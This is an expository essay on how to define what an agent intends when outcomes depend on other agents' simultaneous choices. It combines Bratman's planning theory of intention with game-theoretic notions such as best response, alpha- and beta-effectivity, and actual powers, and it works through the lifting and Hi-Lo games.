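# What an agent intends when the outcome depends on other agents' simultaneous choices

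## Intention, simultaneous choice and best response

An intention is the state of mind of someone who has settled on doing something or bringing something about. Philosophers of action study what this state consists in, how it leads to action and how it differs from desire and belief. Most of their examples involve a single agent, such as a person boiling water or catching a train, whose success depends on her own conduct and a little luck. But when two people carry a table, or two firms each pick a technical standard, the outcome depends on what both do. Game theory, a branch of economics and mathematics, studies choices of this kind. It has exact terms for what each agent can do, believes and prefers, but no standard term for what she intends. Roy (2008) points out in *Thinking before Acting* that deliberation in game theory starts only from preferences and information, and that earlier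 intentions play no part in it. A definition of intention for such cases therefore has to draw on both fields.

### Intentions as parts of plans

An older approach, the desire-belief model, treats an intention as a combination of desires and beliefs. To intend to start the car is to want to start it and to have suitable beliefs about how. Bratman (1984) rejects this reduction in *Two Faces of Intention*. He argues that people are planners who settle in advance what they will do, sometimes between options that seem equally good given their desires and beliefs. Suppose a traveller finds the coastal and the inland route equally attractive and picks the coast. She likes the coast no better than before, but she now looks for a hotel there. Her decision has changed something that is hard to describe as a new desire or a new belief about the merits of the routes.

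Bratman (1987) built this thought into the planning theory, which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. An intention commits the agent, in that she will normally act on it when the time comes unless she revises it, whereas she can have a desire for years and never act on it. The commitment also makes the intention fairly stable. She can give it up for good reason, but she does not constantly reconsider it.

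An intention also prompts reasoning about means. Someone who intends to go to Paris must at some point decide how to get there and, if by train, which train to take. She can leave the details until she needs them, but she is incoherent if she never considers the question. And an intention rules out incompatible options before she weighs them. If she has decided to spend the summer abroad, she does not compare summer jobs at home. Bratman calls this a "filter of admissibility". It rests on a requirement of consistency, which is that the agent should be able to carry out all her intentions together in a world where her beliefs are true.

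Bratman's original reason for meeting these demands is practical. Intentions that fit together help a person coordinate with her later self and with other people, who can rely on her to do what she intends. Bratman (2016) adds that planning suits agents with limited resources and supports self-governance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out a dilemma for this practical defence. If the general benefits of meeting the demands give an agent reason to meet them in each case, then merely deciding to do something silly seems to create a reason to do it. If they do not, she has reason to keep up a pattern of reasoning that is irrational in the case before her. Some philosophers conclude that there are no separate demands on intentions, only reasons for and against acts. A definition of what an agent intends can largely avoid this dispute, because it relies on the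 roles that intentions normally play, while the dispute is about whether an agent who departs from those roles makes a mistake.

### Desires, predictions and side effects

The demand for consistency already separates intentions from desires. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball and finish his paper today while knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

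Predicting one's own conduct is not enough for intending it. A commuter may predict from long experience that she will be late without intending to be late. She takes no steps towards being late and would be glad to be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether an intention requires such a prediction. Many hold that whoever intends to do something believes that she will do it, and they point to how odd it sounds to say "I intend to do A, but I might not do it". Bratman defends a weaker requirement. In one of his examples, he plays a difficult video game and doubts that he will hit the target. He argues that an intention to hit it would still be consistent with his beliefs, because he does not believe that success is impossible. This disagreement becomes important when success depends on someone else, since an agent is seldom sure what another will do.

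A foreseen side effect is something the agent expects her action to cause but does not aim at. The Encyclopedia's entry discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's case of a man who pumps water into a house to earn his pay. He learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He knows that he is poisoning the people inside, but he neither wants nor intends to. McMahan (1994) gives the standard pair of cases from the ethics of war. A terror bomber attacks a city so that its government, fearing more slaughter, will surrender. A tactical bomber attacks a military facility and foresees that some civilians will die. On the usual view, only the terror bomber intends harm to civilians. The planning theory suggests why. If the civilians left before the raid, the terror bomber would have to find a new target, while the tactical bomber could fly on as planned. However, McMahan notes that one may question whether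 even the terror bomber *necessarily* intends the harm.

The pumping man also shows, on the Encyclopedia's reading, that a person can do something intentionally without intending to, since he poisons the household in this way. Bratman's main argument that this is possible uses a second video game. He plays both games at once, one with each hand, and there is a reward for hitting either target. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. He hits target 1 through skill, and so intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, then by symmetry he also intended to hit target 2, and the two intentions together contradict what he knows. Yet it was sensible to try both games. Bratman concludes that he intended neither hit. Hugh McCann objects that this conclusion multiplies states that look like intentions, and one can avoid it by allowing that good reasons sometimes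 outweigh the demand for consistency. Either way, an observer cannot infer what an agent intends simply from what she brings about intentionally.

### Agents, profiles and best responses

A game in the technical sense has a set of *agents*, each with a set of available *actions*. An *action profile*, or joint action, lists one action for each agent. The profile determines the *outcome*, which is what results from everyone's actions together. Some presentations, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), identify the outcome with the profile itself. Roy distinguishes the two and uses a function to assign an outcome to each profile. This is more convenient for studying intention, because different profiles can lead to the same state of affairs, and an agent may care only about the state of affairs. A *payoff* is a number that measures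 how much an agent prefers what results, and it can reflect anything she cares about.

The agents choose *simultaneously*, meaning that each chooses without first seeing what the other chose. They can still choose at different times. If Ann seals her decision in an envelope on Monday and Bob makes his on Tuesday without opening it, their choices are simultaneous.

Ann must therefore act on a belief about Bob, which game theorists represent as a probability for each of his actions. Her expected payoff from an action *a* is the average of the payoffs it might bring, weighted by those probabilities:

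EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b*) · *u*(*a*, *b*)

Here *b* runs over Bob's actions, *p*(*b*) is the probability Ann gives to *b*, and *u*(*a*, *b*) is her payoff if she does *a* and he does *b*. An action is a *best response* to her belief if no other action has a higher expected payoff. She may have more than one best response, and any of them may turn out badly, since each is best only given what she believes. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every agent's action is a best response to what the others actually do, so no agent would gain by changing only their own action.

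Roy thinks uncertainty about another agent's choice is fundamentally different from uncertainty about nature. He contrasts games with Leonard Savage's example of a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl and does not know whether the sixth is rotten. The state of the egg does not depend on what the cook expects or prefers. But Bob's choice depends on what he expects Ann to do, and Ann knows this, so her expectation about him has to take account of his expectation about her. Robert Stalnaker, whom the Encyclopedia's entry quotes, disagrees. He holds that other people's acts are "just facts about an uncertain world" and that rational choice needs no special concept to deal with them. Both positions can use the formula above, but they differ over how Ann should arrive at her probabilities. Roy's contrast matters more for a theory of intention than for the formula, because Bob, unlike the egg,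 has intentions to which Ann's can respond.

### The lifting game and the Hi-Lo game

In the lifting game, Ann and Bob stand at opposite ends of a heavy load, and each chooses whether to lift. Lifting lowers the lifter's payoff by 1. The load rises only if both lift, and if it rises, each player's payoff goes up by 4. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob lifts | Bob does not lift |
|---|---|---|
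| **Ann lifts** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **Ann does not lift** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Let *q* be the probability Ann assigns to Bob lifting. If she lifts, her expected payoff is 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1. If she does not, she gets 0 whatever he does, so lifting is a best response if *q* is at least 1/4. There are Nash equilibria where both lift and where neither lifts, because an agent who deviated alone would drop from 3 to 0 in the first case and from 0 to −1 in the second.

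In the Hi-Lo game, two players each pick one of two labels, Hi or Lo. Each player gets 2 if both pick Hi, 1 if both pick Lo, and nothing if their picks differ.

| | Bob plays Hi | Bob plays Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann gives probability *q* to Bob's playing Hi, she expects 2*q* from Hi and 1 − *q* from Lo, so Hi is a best response if *q* is at least 1/3. Again there are two equilibria, one in which both play Hi and one in which both play Lo. Both agents prefer the first, but an agent who is confident that the other will play Lo does best by playing Lo, and the definition of a best response does not require her to expect anything else.

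Each game also has an equilibrium in which both agents randomise, lifting with probability 1/4 or playing Hi with probability 1/3. At those probabilities, each agent is indifferent between the two actions. The expected payoff is 0 in the lifting game and 2/3 in Hi-Lo, which is less than the agents get by both playing Lo. Randomising makes sense for someone who must keep an opponent guessing, but here each agent wants the other to know its choice, as the Encyclopedia's entry on game theory observes of Hi-Lo.

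In the lifting game, Ann has a safe action, because not lifting guarantees her 0. An agent risks a loss only by lifting. In Hi-Lo, neither action is safe. The lifting game also shows that different profiles can produce the same state of affairs, since three of its four profiles leave the load on the ground and differ only in who, if anyone, tried to lift it.

### Why an action's result no longer fixes the intention

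When an agent decides alone and knows what each of her actions leads to, she can, as Roy says, realise any outcome among her options by picking the action that yields it. Choosing an action then amounts to choosing its result, so "she intends what her action brings about" is a workable rule, side effects aside.

Suppose Ann lifts in the lifting game. Her action alone neither raises the load nor keeps it down. Because Bob's choice is hidden from her, her beliefs, preferences and reasoning are the same whether or not he lifts, and it would be strange if her intention were different. Yet applying the rule to what actually happens would make it different. If Bob lifted, she would have intended the load to rise, and if he did not, she would have intended to strain at it in vain.

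One could instead apply the rule to the outcome she thinks most likely. If she gives Bob's lifting a probability of 0.3, lifting is still her best response, with an expected payoff of 0.2, although she thinks the load will probably stay where it is. This version of the rule implies that she intends to lift alone and lose 1, the result she most wants to avoid. Saying that she intends everything her action leaves possible does not help either, because the load cannot both rise and stay down, and an agent with consistent intentions does not intend both.

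Appealing to equilibrium does not fix the rule either. Two agents who respond optimally to correct beliefs about each other's choices play an equilibrium, but when they choose simultaneously, their beliefs may be wrong. In Hi-Lo, suppose Ann is certain that Bob will play Lo, so she plays Lo, while Bob is certain that Ann will play Hi, so he plays Hi. Each has made a best response to what they believed, and both get nothing. Presumably both intended something better than a mismatch, but an observer cannot tell what it was from the profile they produced or its payoffs.

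Several accounts could replace the rule. The most cautious limits Ann's intentions to her own action and what it produces regardless of what Bob does. Bratman also allows her to intend that the two of them do something together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives his formula as "I intend that we J", where J is the joint activity. He adds further conditions, including that each of them intends their detailed plans to fit together. Roy represents an intention as a restriction on the outcomes of the game. Another account treats Ann's intention as a best response to the intentions she ascribes to Bob. In theories of team reasoning, Ann starts from the question "what should we do?" and intends her part in the profile that is best for the group. On a causal approach, Ann intended an outcome if guaranteeing it under another action would have made that action just as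 good for her. An observer who sees only what Ann and Bob did can also infer the intentions that would best explain it.

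## What an agent does and what it can secure

Ann can intend to lift, and she can intend that the load rise. *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy 2007) distinguishes these two kinds of intention. An *action intention* is an intention to perform some action, such as taking the plane to France. An *outcome intention* is an intention that some state of affairs hold, such as being in France next week. Ann can carry out her intention to lift on her own, but the load will not rise without Bob. One response is to let an agent intend only outcomes she can bring about whatever the others do.

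Van Hees and Roy represent an outcome intention as the set of all outcomes in which the agent gets what she intends. The intention to hear Bob Dylan in Paris is the set of outcomes in which she hears him and is in Paris. An agent's outcome intentions must all overlap, and the smallest set among them is her most detailed end. Action intentions are plans, possibly partial, for the points at which she has a choice. If she chooses only once, as in the lifting game and Hi-Lo, a plan is just an action.

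The model also requires the agent to have a plan whose possible results all lie within her most detailed end. Van Hees and Roy point out that this requirement on means also limits her ends. Suppose someone can take 40 for certain or toss a coin. Heads pays 100, and tails lets her choose between 0 and 200. She should accept the toss and take the 200 if tails comes up. But that plan may also end at 100, so she cannot intend to get 200, although she wants it most. They defend this result with the example of a lottery, where it is reasonable to say that a person intends to buy a ticket but much less reasonable to say that he intends to win.

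They leave games aside, so in their examples only chance affects whether a plan achieves its result. In the lifting game, that depends on Bob's choice instead of the coin.

### Alpha- and beta-effectivity

Let *o*(*a*, *b*) be the outcome when Ann does *a* and Bob does *b*, and let *X* be a set of outcomes, such as those in which the load is up. Ann can have power over *X* in two senses:

- She is *alpha-effective* for *X* if she has an action *a* such that, for every *b*, *o*(*a*, *b*) is in *X*.
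- She is *beta-effective* for *X* if, for every *b*, she has an action *a* such that *o*(*a*, *b*) is in *X*.

Ann is alpha-effective for a set of outcomes *X*, or can *secure* it, if she has one action that leads to an outcome in *X* whatever Bob does. She is beta-effective for *X* if, for each action Bob might take, she has some action that leads to an outcome in *X*. If Ann can secure *X*, she is also beta-effective for it, because she can use the same action against each of Bob's. She is beta-effective for *X* exactly when Bob cannot secure the complement of *X*, since both mean that none of his actions rules out an outcome in *X*.

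In the lifting game, Ann can secure that the load stays down by not lifting. She cannot secure that it rises, and she is not even beta-effective for that outcome, because if Bob stands still, nothing she does will raise the load. In Hi-Lo, she cannot secure a match, because whichever label she picks, Bob can pick the other. But she is beta-effective for a match, because for each label Bob might pick, she has a choice that matches it.

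In Hi-Lo, Ann does not see Bob's label. If she did, she could secure a match by following the policy of copying it. Werner (2025) points out more generally, in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, that information gives an agent more strategies, just as someone who wakes in a dark hotel room can do much more once she finds the light switch. Ann has two strategies when she can't see Bob's choice and would have four if she could, because she could pick either label in response to each of his.

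Beta-effectivity is therefore a poor guide to what people can achieve when they choose at the same time. Ann is beta-effective for a match and Bob is beta-effective for a mismatch, but they cannot both succeed. Securing does not lead to this conflict, because if Ann takes an action that secures *X* and Bob takes one that secures *Y*, the outcome lies in both sets.

In some games the two kinds of power coincide. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) calls such games *tight*, meaning that a group can force *X* whenever the others cannot force its opposite. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) gives a computer-checked treatment of the two-player case, where for every set of outcomes, either Player 1 can enforce it or Player 2 can enforce its complement. Hi-Lo fails this condition because Ann cannot enforce a match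 and Bob cannot enforce a mismatch. The lifting game meets it if the outcomes specify only where the load ends up. If they also specify who lifted, the game fails the condition, because Ann is beta-effective for "nobody lifts alone" but cannot secure it. So whether an agent's powers depend on seeing the other's choice can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes.

### What the pair can secure

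Under the definition in *Beyond Ability* (2026), a coalition can enforce *X* if its members have a joint action that results in *X* whatever the other agents do. Ann and Bob are the only agents here, so as a coalition they can enforce anything that some action profile produces.

| State of affairs | Can Ann secure it? | Is Ann beta-effective for it? | Can the pair secure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The load stays down | yes | yes | yes |
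| The load rises | no | no | yes |
| The labels match | no | yes | yes |
| The labels differ | no | yes | yes |
| Both play Hi | no | no | yes |

The last column includes outcomes that neither agent wants. In Werner's example, Joan and Fred arrange to meet at a chess tournament at noon. Each can be there then, so together they can meet. He stresses that such an ability implies only that suitable strategies exist. The agents may never adopt them, and coordinating them can take considerable effort. So the fact that Ann and Bob can raise the load together is no evidence that either of them intends to raise it.

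### What an action leaves open

Logicians study these powers with *concurrent game structures*. Ciardelli (2026), in *Inquisitive Action Logic*, defines one as a set of stages, a non-empty set of actions for each agent at each stage, and a rule that assigns a next stage to every action profile. The lifting game and Hi-Lo each have one step, but a structure can have many, and it can also serve as the basis for a causal model.

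A list of what Ann can secure doesn't show exactly which outcomes each of her actions leaves open. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) therefore separates alpha powers from actual powers. A set of outcomes is an *alpha power* of an agent if one of her actions guarantees an outcome in that set, so any set that contains it is also an alpha power. An *actual power* is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible once she has chosen a particular action.

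In their example, two robots send simultaneous commands to a warehouse gate. Robot *a* can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to robot *b*. When delegation works, it leaves both results possible. If the controller is faulty and closes the gate whenever *a* delegates, the alpha powers of each robot and of the pair stay the same. Robot *a* still has the alpha power {open, closed}, but only because that set contains {closed}. It no longer has the actual power {open, closed}, because none of its actions leaves the decision to *b*.

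If Ann stands still, "down" is the only possible result, and if she lifts, both "up" and "down" are possible. Her actual powers are therefore {down} and {up, down}. If someone bolted the load to the floor, her only actual power would be {down}, but her own alpha powers would not change. By lifting an unbolted load, Ann secures nothing about where it ends up, but she makes it possible for Bob to raise it. An account of what she intends will need that fact, which is missing from a list of what she can secure.

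Ciardelli also distinguishes forcing an outcome from determining an aspect of it. An agent determines the answer to a question if the answer is open beforehand and each of her actions would settle it. Suppose one child moulds a clay animal while another picks the paint without looking. The moulder determines the shape but not the colour, so a third child who asks for a red cat and gets a blue one should complain to the painter. Ann can force the load to stay down by standing still, but she does not determine whether it rises, because lifting would leave that open. In Hi-Lo, neither agent determines whether the labels match.

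### Which patterns of power are possible

A *representation theorem* identifies the combinations of powers that some game could give its players. Ciardelli proves one for the actual powers of individual agents, when there are at least two. Give each agent a list of sets of outcomes. The lists describe the agents' actual powers in some game exactly if they meet three conditions:

- Every agent has at least one set on her list.
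- The sets on each agent's list, taken together, cover the same outcomes as those on every other agent's list.
- If one picks any set from each list, the chosen sets have an outcome in common.

He shows that the conditions suffice by constructing a game. Each agent picks a set from her list and names an outcome. A fixed operation combines the named outcomes into one, like adding hours on a clock. If the combined outcome lies in all the chosen sets, it occurs. Otherwise, a default outcome that the sets share occurs. For any outcome in the set Ann picked, the others can pick sets that also contain it, and one of them can name an outcome that makes the combined outcome equal to it. Ann's action therefore leaves open exactly the outcomes in the set she picked.

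The third condition rules out any game in which Ann can secure that the load rises and Bob can secure that it stays down. It depends on the assumption that each agent can act as she chooses whatever the others do. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption in some of their two-agent theorems, which also cover the powers of the pair. Their example has two people in a room with one chair, where either can sit but not both. If Ann sits, Bob can only stand, and vice versa, so by the usual definition each can secure the chair. Without the assumption, "whatever the others do" in that definition covers only what the others can still do given the agent's action. The assumption holds in the lifting game and Hi-Lo.

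With three agents, the powers of Ann and Bob together constrain those of Bob and Carol together, because Bob can do only one thing at a time. The two-agent conditions do not capture this. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes 2026) extends the results to any finite number of agents. But when the agents act independently, as in ordinary games, the paper's conditions for actual powers have to mention abstract stand-ins for action profiles as well as the powers themselves. So for larger groups, a list of who can bring about what may not be enough to tell whether any game could produce it.

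### Counting only reasonable strategies

An agent may be able to secure an outcome only by doing something foolish. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) excludes such cases by adding preferences to a concurrent game structure. One strategy *strongly dominates* another if it gives the agent a strictly better result whatever the others do. A coalition has the *rational capability* to secure an outcome if it can do so without any member using a strongly dominated strategy. In the paper's example, two vehicles reach an intersection and each can move or wait. Both want to cross, but a crash is the worst result for either. A vehicle has a rational strategy that avoids a crash, but none that guarantees it will eventually get across.

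No action in the lifting game or Hi-Lo is strongly dominated, so the restriction changes nothing in these games. It would matter if someone paid Ann 2 for lifting, whether or not the load rose. She would then get 5 or 1 from lifting and 0 from standing still, so standing still would be strongly dominated. She could still keep the load down by standing still, but it would not be rational.

If Bob received the payment instead, he would be foolish not to lift, and Ann could reasonably expect the load to rise if she lifted too. She would still lack the rational capability to raise it, because the restriction applies only to the coalition's own strategies, and Ann's must work against everything Bob could do, however foolish. Li and colleagues choose this minimal standard so that an agent does not have to reason about what others will choose. Rational capability therefore cannot represent Ann's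 reliance on Bob acting sensibly. It does not favour matching in Hi-Lo either, since two players who mismatch, one playing Hi and the other Lo, use no dominated action.

### Intending only what a plan guarantees

Werner defines planning an outcome as securing it, and he treats planning as a sense of intending. An agent plans an outcome if her current plan achieves it no matter what the other agents do. Such a guarantee is necessary and sufficient in Werner's definition, whereas van Hees and Roy treat it as only necessary for an outcome intention.

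The definition works well for a winning strategy. In Werner's example, a chess player plans to win if the plan that guides him contains a winning strategy. He does not have to guess his opponent's replies, because he has an answer to each of them. The strategy must be one he can use. An average player may be in a winning position but unable to find the winning line, even if his grandmaster opponent can see it. The definition also fits a saboteur in the lifting game. If Ann wants the load to stay down and stands still for that reason, she plans that it stay down, and Bob's choice makes no difference.

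But if Ann lifts in the hope of raising the load, her action leaves both results open, so she plans neither, and the same is true of Bob. On this definition, neither of them could intend to raise the load, even if they had agreed to lift and trusted each other completely. The definition also fails for opponents. Two chess players normally both intend to win, but at most one of them can have a strategy that wins whatever the other does.

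The problem also arises when no one else's choices are involved. The player in Bratman's difficult video game aims at a target that he doubts he will hit, and he cannot guarantee a hit. The lottery example only weakly supports such a strict rule. A ticket holder has almost no chance of winning and no way to improve it, and either fact could explain why it sounds odd to say that he intends to win. Philosophers have also argued for a related restriction, that people can intend only what they control or what their decision settles, but these arguments need not require a guarantee against every possible action of others.

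The definition is also too broad. Werner makes it independent of the agent's beliefs, desires and awareness, so an agent plans every result that her plan guarantees. By this definition, the man who pumps poisoned water to earn his pay plans to poison the household.

Under Werner's separate definition for groups, a group plans an outcome if its members' plans, carried out together, achieve it. If Ann and Bob each plan to lift, the pair plans that the load rise, although neither of them individually plans this. Werner describes this as active cooperation, but his formula does not require cooperation. If Ann plans to choose Hi and Bob plans to choose Lo, their plans together guarantee a mismatch, so by this definition the pair plans the result that both want to avoid.

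### Plans that rely on others

Werner uses the prefix "CO-" for operators that take account of what an agent knows about other agents' plans. For example, Henry loves Sue and knows that she will be at a chess match at ten tomorrow. She would stay away if she knew he was coming. Henry has no strategy that guarantees a meeting whatever Sue does, but he *co-can* meet her, because going to the match will work given Sue's plan. An agent *co-plans* an outcome if her plan achieves it in every course of events that fits her information about the others' plans.

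This definition covers the case in which Ann and Bob trust each other. If Ann's information is that Bob will lift, and she lifts, she thereby co-plans that the load rise. If her information is that he will play Hi, and she plays Hi, she thereby co-plans a match. Because the definition refers to her information, she still co-planned the rise even if Bob unexpectedly stood still.

However, Ann co-plans that the load rise only if she is certain that Bob will lift. If she gives his lifting a probability of 0.9, standing still remains among the plans he may have, so she co-plans nothing about the load, even though her expected payoff is 2.6 from lifting and 0 from standing still. Whenever the probability is at least 1/4 but less than 1, lifting is a best response, but she does not co-plan that the load rise. Most cooperation between people who know each other only moderately well falls in this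 range.

Werner also defines probabilistic planning, in which an agent plans an outcome *with probability p* if her plan brings it about with that probability. If Ann lifts when the probability that Bob lifts is 0.3, she plans with probability 0.3 that the load rise and with probability 0.7 that it stay down. These numbers describe her prospects correctly but don't indicate which result she is lifting for. Requiring a minimum probability would not help, since staying down would meet any minimum that the rise meets.

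Co-planning also fails to separate what an agent intends from what she merely expects. In Werner's story, Sue does not know that Henry will be at the match. Suppose she finds out and goes anyway, because she wants to watch the chess. Given what she now knows, her plan leads to meeting Henry, so she co-plans to meet him even though she would rather avoid him.

### Securing a payoff

Perhaps an agent who cannot secure the outcome she wants at least secures a minimum payoff. An action's *floor* is the worst payoff it can bring. The *maximin* rule is to choose an action with the highest floor. In the lifting game, lifting has a floor of −1 and standing still has a floor of 0, so maximin selects standing still. In Hi-Lo, both actions have a floor of 0, so the rule permits either.

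If Ann cares only about her expected payoff, she can guarantee herself more in Hi-Lo by randomising. Her guarantee is highest when she plays Hi with probability 1/3 and Lo with probability 2/3, as she does in the equilibrium where both agents randomise. This gives her an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever Bob does, but she plays Lo more often than Hi even though both agents would most like to meet at Hi.

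A floor supplements the idea of securing with a measure of risk. An action with a floor of *u* secures the set of outcomes worth at least *u* to the agent. Werner uses a floor as a supplement in his "pessimistic but safe" measure, which applies to a strategy that already forces some goal and gives the worst payoff the agent might receive while pursuing it. Ann's measure is 0 for keeping the load down and undefined for raising it, because none of her strategies forces the load to rise.

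The floor is a worse account of intention than the guarantee it was meant to improve on. When Ann lifts, she secures a payoff of at least −1. That cannot be her aim, since she could have been certain of 0 by standing still. She accepts the lower floor for a chance at 3, and whether that chance is worth taking depends on what she believes about Bob. In Hi-Lo, the floor is the same for an agent who plays Hi hoping for 2 and for one who plays Lo because she expects Bob to play it.

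## Whether one can intend an outcome that others help to decide

When Ann lifts for the chance of a payoff of 3, it is natural to say that she intends the load to rise. She cannot secure that outcome, so Werner's definition rules the intention out. Philosophers have proposed weaker requirements that seem to rule it out too. Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, takes three of them from a list by Bratman:

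- The *own-action condition*: one can intend only one's own actions.
- The *control condition*: one can intend only what one believes one can control.
- The *settle condition*: one can intend only what one believes one's intending it settles.

Each condition can serve as the first premise of an argument about Ann. The second premise is a fact about her situation: the load's rise consists partly of Bob's action, or she does not believe that she controls it, or Bob's free choice prevents her intention from settling whether the load rises. The conclusion is always that she can intend to lift but cannot intend that the load rise. Critics mostly attack the first premise, although Bratman disputes the second in his reply to the settle condition.

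### Only one's own actions

Annette Baier wrote in 1976 that a person's intentions must concern "my own future actions". Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, quotes her and lists Frederick Stoutland and John Searle among the other defenders of this view. Ordinary grammar supports it, because people usually intend *to do* something, and the person who intends it is the one who is to do it. A defender can treat "Ann intends that the load rise" as short for "Ann intends to do what it takes to make the load rise".

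Bratman rejects the condition. *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman* includes one of his counterexamples, a parent who intends that his son tidy his room. The tidying is the son's action, but the parent can look for ways to bring it about and avoid plans that would interfere with it, as the planning theory expects of someone with an intention.

A defender will redescribe the case and say that the parent intends only to *get* his son to tidy the room. Bruce Vermazen called this the "piggy-back" thesis, because it holds that every intention about something else depends on an intention to act. Núñez answers with a general who intends his troops to march south tomorrow. In the morning he issues the order, certain that they will obey, and by the afternoon he no longer intends to do anything about it. The piggy-back thesis implies that he has stopped intending that they march. But if a lieutenant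 who had trouble deciphering the order asked him what he intended, he would say that the troops are to march south. It would also be irrational for him to decide to cut their provisions if he believed that this would stop the march, whereas it would not be irrational if he merely hoped that they would march.

Núñez quotes Kirk Ludwig's argument for the redescription. Suppose Ludwig intends that Bud and Pearl sit together at his party but forgets to invite them. They hear about it, turn up anyway and happen to sit side by side. Ludwig gets what he wanted, but he has not carried out his intention, because he did nothing in pursuit of it. Ludwig concludes that to intend that something happen is to intend to bring it about. Núñez replies that the goal did not guide anything Ludwig thought or did, and that this is enough to explain why the intention failed. He contrasts this case with Harry Frankfurt's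 driver, who coasts downhill, happy with his speed and direction and ready to steer if necessary. If the car reaches the intended spot without the driver touching the wheel, the driver's intention succeeds, although he did nothing to bring this about.

Ferrero shows what is right in the own-action condition by separating what an intention is about from what it takes to carry it out. To carry out an intention, the agent has to reach the goal through her own powers, though watching events and standing ready to step in can be enough. This requirement holds for intentions in general, so it need not be part of what each one is about. If Bob and a passer-by raise the load while Ann is tying her shoe, she has not carried out her intention that it rise, but it does not follow that she intended only her own lifting.

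### Control without a guarantee

Someone who gives up the own-action condition can still distinguish Ann from the general, because the general has authority over his troops and Ann has none over Bob. Núñez therefore asks how much control an intention might require.

Núñez accepts that to intend an end, an agent must at least not believe it is wholly beyond her influence. A person who wants today to be sunny can do nothing to make sunshine more likely, so she has no steps to take and nothing to avoid. Requiring control over every relevant factor would be too strict, because a passenger could not then intend to go to San Francisco by train, since he does not control whether the train comes. Núñez settles on a requirement between these two. An agent believes that an end is under her control if she believes, given what she expects of the rest of the world, that it would come about at least partly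 because she intended it.

Núñez then argues that intending an outcome does not require even this much control. Suppose you play chess against someone much stronger. You do not believe you would win if you intended to, but winning matters enough to you to be worth pursuing. You can still treat it as your goal, plan for it and choose moves with it in mind. Since winning is something you would do yourself, the control condition fails even for an agent's own actions. He admits that the case will not persuade anyone who thinks people can intend only what they believe they will do.

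If Ann thinks the probability that Bob will lift is *q*, then for her the load has no chance of rising if she stands still and a chance of *q* if she lifts. She meets the minimal requirement whenever *q* is above 0. At 0.99 she probably meets the stronger requirement too, since she can count on Bob as the passenger counts on the train. At 0.5 she does not, because she has no settled expectation about what he will do.

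The minimal requirement has an odd consequence in Hi-Lo. If Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to play either label, the chance of a match is 1/2 whichever she picks. She then cannot influence whether the labels match, so she cannot intend a match as such. But she can intend that *both play Hi*, because playing Hi rather than Lo raises the chance of that outcome from 0 to 1/2.

### Settling what another person will do

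Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, describes intentions as attitudes "that resolve deliberative questions, thereby settling issues that are up to you". An intention settles an issue in the world, because it causes the agent to act, and in her mind, because it represents the issue as turning out one way. For Ann, this leads to the following argument:

1. To intend that the load rise, Ann must regard her intention as settling whether it rises.
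2. The load rises only if Bob lifts, and whether he lifts is up to him.
3. So Ann cannot regard her intention as settling whether the load rises.
4. So she cannot intend that it rise.

Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, finds several problems here, including one about causal power and one about authority. If Ann's intention settled what both of them do, Bob would have nothing left to settle. And even if Ann could decide for Bob, they would hardly be sharing the lifting. Yet people who act together seem committed to the whole activity, and such a commitment looks like an intention.

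Velleman proposes conditional intentions, in which each agent intends that they act together so long as the other intends likewise. Neither intention settles the matter alone, but once both agents have one, both conditions are met. Roth objects that if Ann's intention depends on Bob's and his depends on hers, hers in effect depends on itself. Such intentions are as compatible with doing nothing as with acting. Likewise, in the lifting game, "I lift if and only if you do" is true of both agents when both lift and when neither does, and these are the game's two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. Ann also has to choose without seeing whether Bob meets her condition, so the proposal helps her only if they have told each other their intentions beforehand.

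Another version puts the condition inside what each agent intends, so that Ann intends that *they lift, so long as Bob intends likewise*. She can have this intention whatever Bob intends. Roth compares it to intending to pay someone 1,000 dollars so long as one does not snap one's fingers in the next minute. One can avoid paying by snapping them. If Bob's intention depends on Ann's, she can avoid lifting just as easily by dropping hers, since he will then drop his and the condition will fail. Roth concludes that her intention does not commit her to the activity.

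Bratman keeps the unconditional "I intend that we J" and disputes step 3. Ann cannot decide for Bob, but she may be able to predict that he will intend the same thing, much as someone who plans to sunbathe relies on a weather forecast. In Bratman's later formulation, which *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman* sets out, Ann and Bob will do J if both act as they intend. Each keeps the intention if and only if the other does, because each knows whether the other still has it and adjusts accordingly. Ann's intention then helps settle whether they J through its effect on Bob's intention, and he remains free to decide.

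Roth raises two objections to a simple appeal to prediction, though he grants that Bratman's own account is subtler and escapes his criticism. In the first, you have a friend who would never get round to joining a protest. You suggest lunch and a film downtown, with just enough time between them for the protest, and you predict that he will join in when you both come across it. You can then intend that you both join, but you are using his predictable behaviour instead of treating him as a partner.

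His second objection is that Ann has to predict her own intention in order to form it. She can rely on Bob's intention only if it is well founded, and it is well founded only if she will intend to lift too. But once she has predicted that she will, she has nothing left to decide.

This objection is weaker when the agents choose simultaneously. Ann only needs to predict that Bob will lift. If he maximizes his expected payoff, he will lift as long as he thinks she is more than 25% likely to lift. He may be wrong about her, but he cannot find out in time to stop. Ann can estimate what he believes from what he has seen her do before, without first settling her own choice. Roth holds that she must also ask whether Bob's belief about her is warranted, but whether Bob lifts does not depend on the answer.

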